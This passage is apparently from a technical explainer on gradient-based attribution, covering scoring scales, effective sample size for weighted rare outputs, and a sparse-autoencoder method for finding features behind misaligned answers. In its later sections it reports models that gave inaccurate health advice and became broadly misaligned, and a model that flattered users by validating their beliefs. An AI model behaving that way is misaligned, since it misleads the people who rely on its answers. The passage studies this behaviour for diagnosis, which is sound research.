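In the last row, removing the component would eliminate nine out of ten occurrences of the output, yet its score to three decimal places is 0.000. The score is this low because the component's effect is small on the probability scale, not because of sampling noise or approximation error. An analyst would be wrong only to conclude that the component has little to do with the output.

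For one output from one prompt, the choice of scale doesn't change the ranking of gradient scores, because converting from the log scale multiplies every score by the same $p$. It can change the ranking of averages over several prompts. Suppose the output has a probability of 0.001 on one prompt and 0.000001 on another, and two components have these log-scale scores:

| Component | Score on first prompt | Score on second prompt | Average, log scale | Average, probability scale |
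|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 5 | 2.55 | 0.00005 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00025 |

Component A ranks first on the log scale and B on the probability scale. The probability scale suits an analyst who wants to reduce the total number of such outputs, because nearly all of them come from the first prompt. The log scale gives both prompts equal weight.

The log scale has the opposite weakness when an output is almost certain. If a model refuses a request with probability 0.999999, the gradient of the refusal's log-probability is about one millionth, so every component that supports the refusal gets a tiny score. Scores computed on the log-odds avoid both problems.

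### A few outputs can dominate the average

A behavior such as giving harmful advice can take many different wordings, each of which is extremely unlikely. Even an ordinary 100-token answer has a probability of only $8\times10^{-31}$ if each token had a probability of 0.5. To explain the behavior as a whole, a researcher has to average over its wordings:

$$\nabla\ln P(E)=\sum_{y\in E}\frac{P(y)}{P(E)}\,\nabla\ln P(y)$$

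$E$ is the set of outputs that count as the behavior, and each output $y$ has a weight equal to its share of the behavior's total probability. If the outputs are random samples from the model, a plain average is enough, because likely wordings already come up more often. If they come from a steered or retrained copy, each one needs an importance weight, and a few outputs may have far more weight than the rest.

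The effective sample size measures how much this matters. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) defines it as the number of samples from the original distribution that would give an equally precise estimate. That number is usually impossible to calculate, so researchers use the formula for the lender's unequally weighted loans, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights.

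Suppose a researcher has 100 rare outputs, one with a weight of 50 and 99 with a weight of 0.5. The weights add up to 99.5 and their squares to 2,524.75, so the effective sample size is $99.5^2/2{,}524.75=3.9$. *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026) interprets this number as the average number of pairs of outputs, drawn at random in proportion to their weights, needed to get a pair containing the same output twice.

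The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the effective sample size, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains. If a feature's attribution scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.05 here and would be 0.01 with 100 equally weighted outputs.

The formula uses only the weights, but the precision also depends on what the researcher is averaging. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* warns that the same weighted samples can estimate one quantity well and another very badly. A feature that scores 0.02 on all 100 outputs averages 0.02 whatever the weights. A feature that scores 0.40 on the heavy output and zero on the others averages 0.20, and its average would fall to zero if that output were missing.

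A high effective sample size can also be misleading. If the heavy output had never turned up, the other 99 would have equal weights and an effective sample size of 99, the highest possible, but the sample would be missing about half of the behavior. Yang and colleagues make this point about their own method, in which retraining can concentrate on a few easy ways of producing the event and make others less likely to appear. They use the effective sample size to adjust the training, but say it can't guarantee that the sample covers everything important.

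### Comparing misaligned and acceptable answers

OpenAI's method starts from answers that researchers have already seen. In December 2025, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used it to look for the internal features behind unwanted answers. The features come from a sparse autoencoder, typically with about two million of them. The procedure is:

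1. Find prompts to which the model sometimes gives a misaligned answer and sometimes an acceptable one, and pair up the two kinds of answer.
2. For each answer, score every feature at each token of the prompt and average over the tokens.
3. Subtract each feature's score for the acceptable answer from its score for the misaligned one, and average the differences over all pairs.
4. Keep the 100 features with the largest differences.

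The score for feature $i$ at one token is

$$\delta_i=-(g\cdot d_i)\,\bigl((a-\bar a)\cdot d_i\bigr)$$

where $a$ is the model's activation at that token, $\bar a$ is the average activation over many prompts, $d_i$ is the feature's direction, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss. The loss is minus the log-probability of the answer, so a rare answer does not get tiny scores merely because it is rare.

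Both answers follow the same prompt, so a feature's activation is the same for both and only the gradient differs. If a feature's activation is 2 units above its average, and each unit adds 0.30 to the log-probability of the misaligned answer and 0.25 to that of the acceptable one, its scores are 0.60 and 0.50, a difference of 0.10. A feature that raises both log-probabilities equally gets a difference of zero, however important it is to each answer. The method can also miss a feature that becomes active only after the model has begun to answer, because it scores only the tokens of the prompt.

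Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied the method to two models. They used 35 pairs of answers from a model that had learned to give inaccurate health information and became misaligned more broadly, and 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs in an undesirable way.

They then tested the top 100 features by steering, suppressing each one in the misaligned model and strengthening it in a separate model without the problem, and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. Many of the features changed the rate of the unwanted behavior more than random features typically did. Compared with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the two models, the features chosen by attribution included more that worked and had a larger average effect.

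One feature, associated with provocative and extreme language, ranked first in both cases. Strengthening it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other feature tested in either case.

The steering experiments are good evidence that these features can cause the behavior, because they intervene on the model and don't rely on the attribution scores. They don't show how many of the model's unsteered misaligned answers each feature causes. Steering may also activate a feature more strongly than any ordinary prompt does.

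The experiments provide even less evidence about particular features with low scores. Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered only features that ranked near the top of one of the two lists, plus random features as a baseline. They acknowledge that saturation can make the scores inaccurate, but they would probably never have steered a feature whose score was wrongly zero.

The pairs may also leave out some causes of misalignment. Even if the 35 pairs were a random sample, a mechanism absent from all of them could account for up to about 9% of similar pairs by the rule of three. With 148 pairs, the limit is about 2%. These limits apply only to prompts that readily produce both kinds of answer. If a prompt produced a misaligned answer one time in a million, researchers would need to sample about a million answers to get one pair.

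Averaging the pairs equally also changes what the scores measure. Suppose one prompt leads to a misaligned answer 10% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, and each contributes one pair. If users send both prompts equally often, the first produces 100 times as many misaligned answers, but the two count the same in the average. A feature that matters only for the second prompt could therefore rank highly even though it causes about 1% of the misaligned answers.

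Researchers could get rarer answers from a steered copy of the model, as Angell and colleagues did, and score them in the original model with importance weights. But a copy steered in one direction will mostly produce answers that depend on that direction, so the features behind them may look more important than they are. The weights correct for this only if the sample also includes misaligned answers that arise in other ways. Dupre la Tour and Mossing recommend using answers the model itself produced, which avoids the problem but limits the method to behavior common enough to sample.
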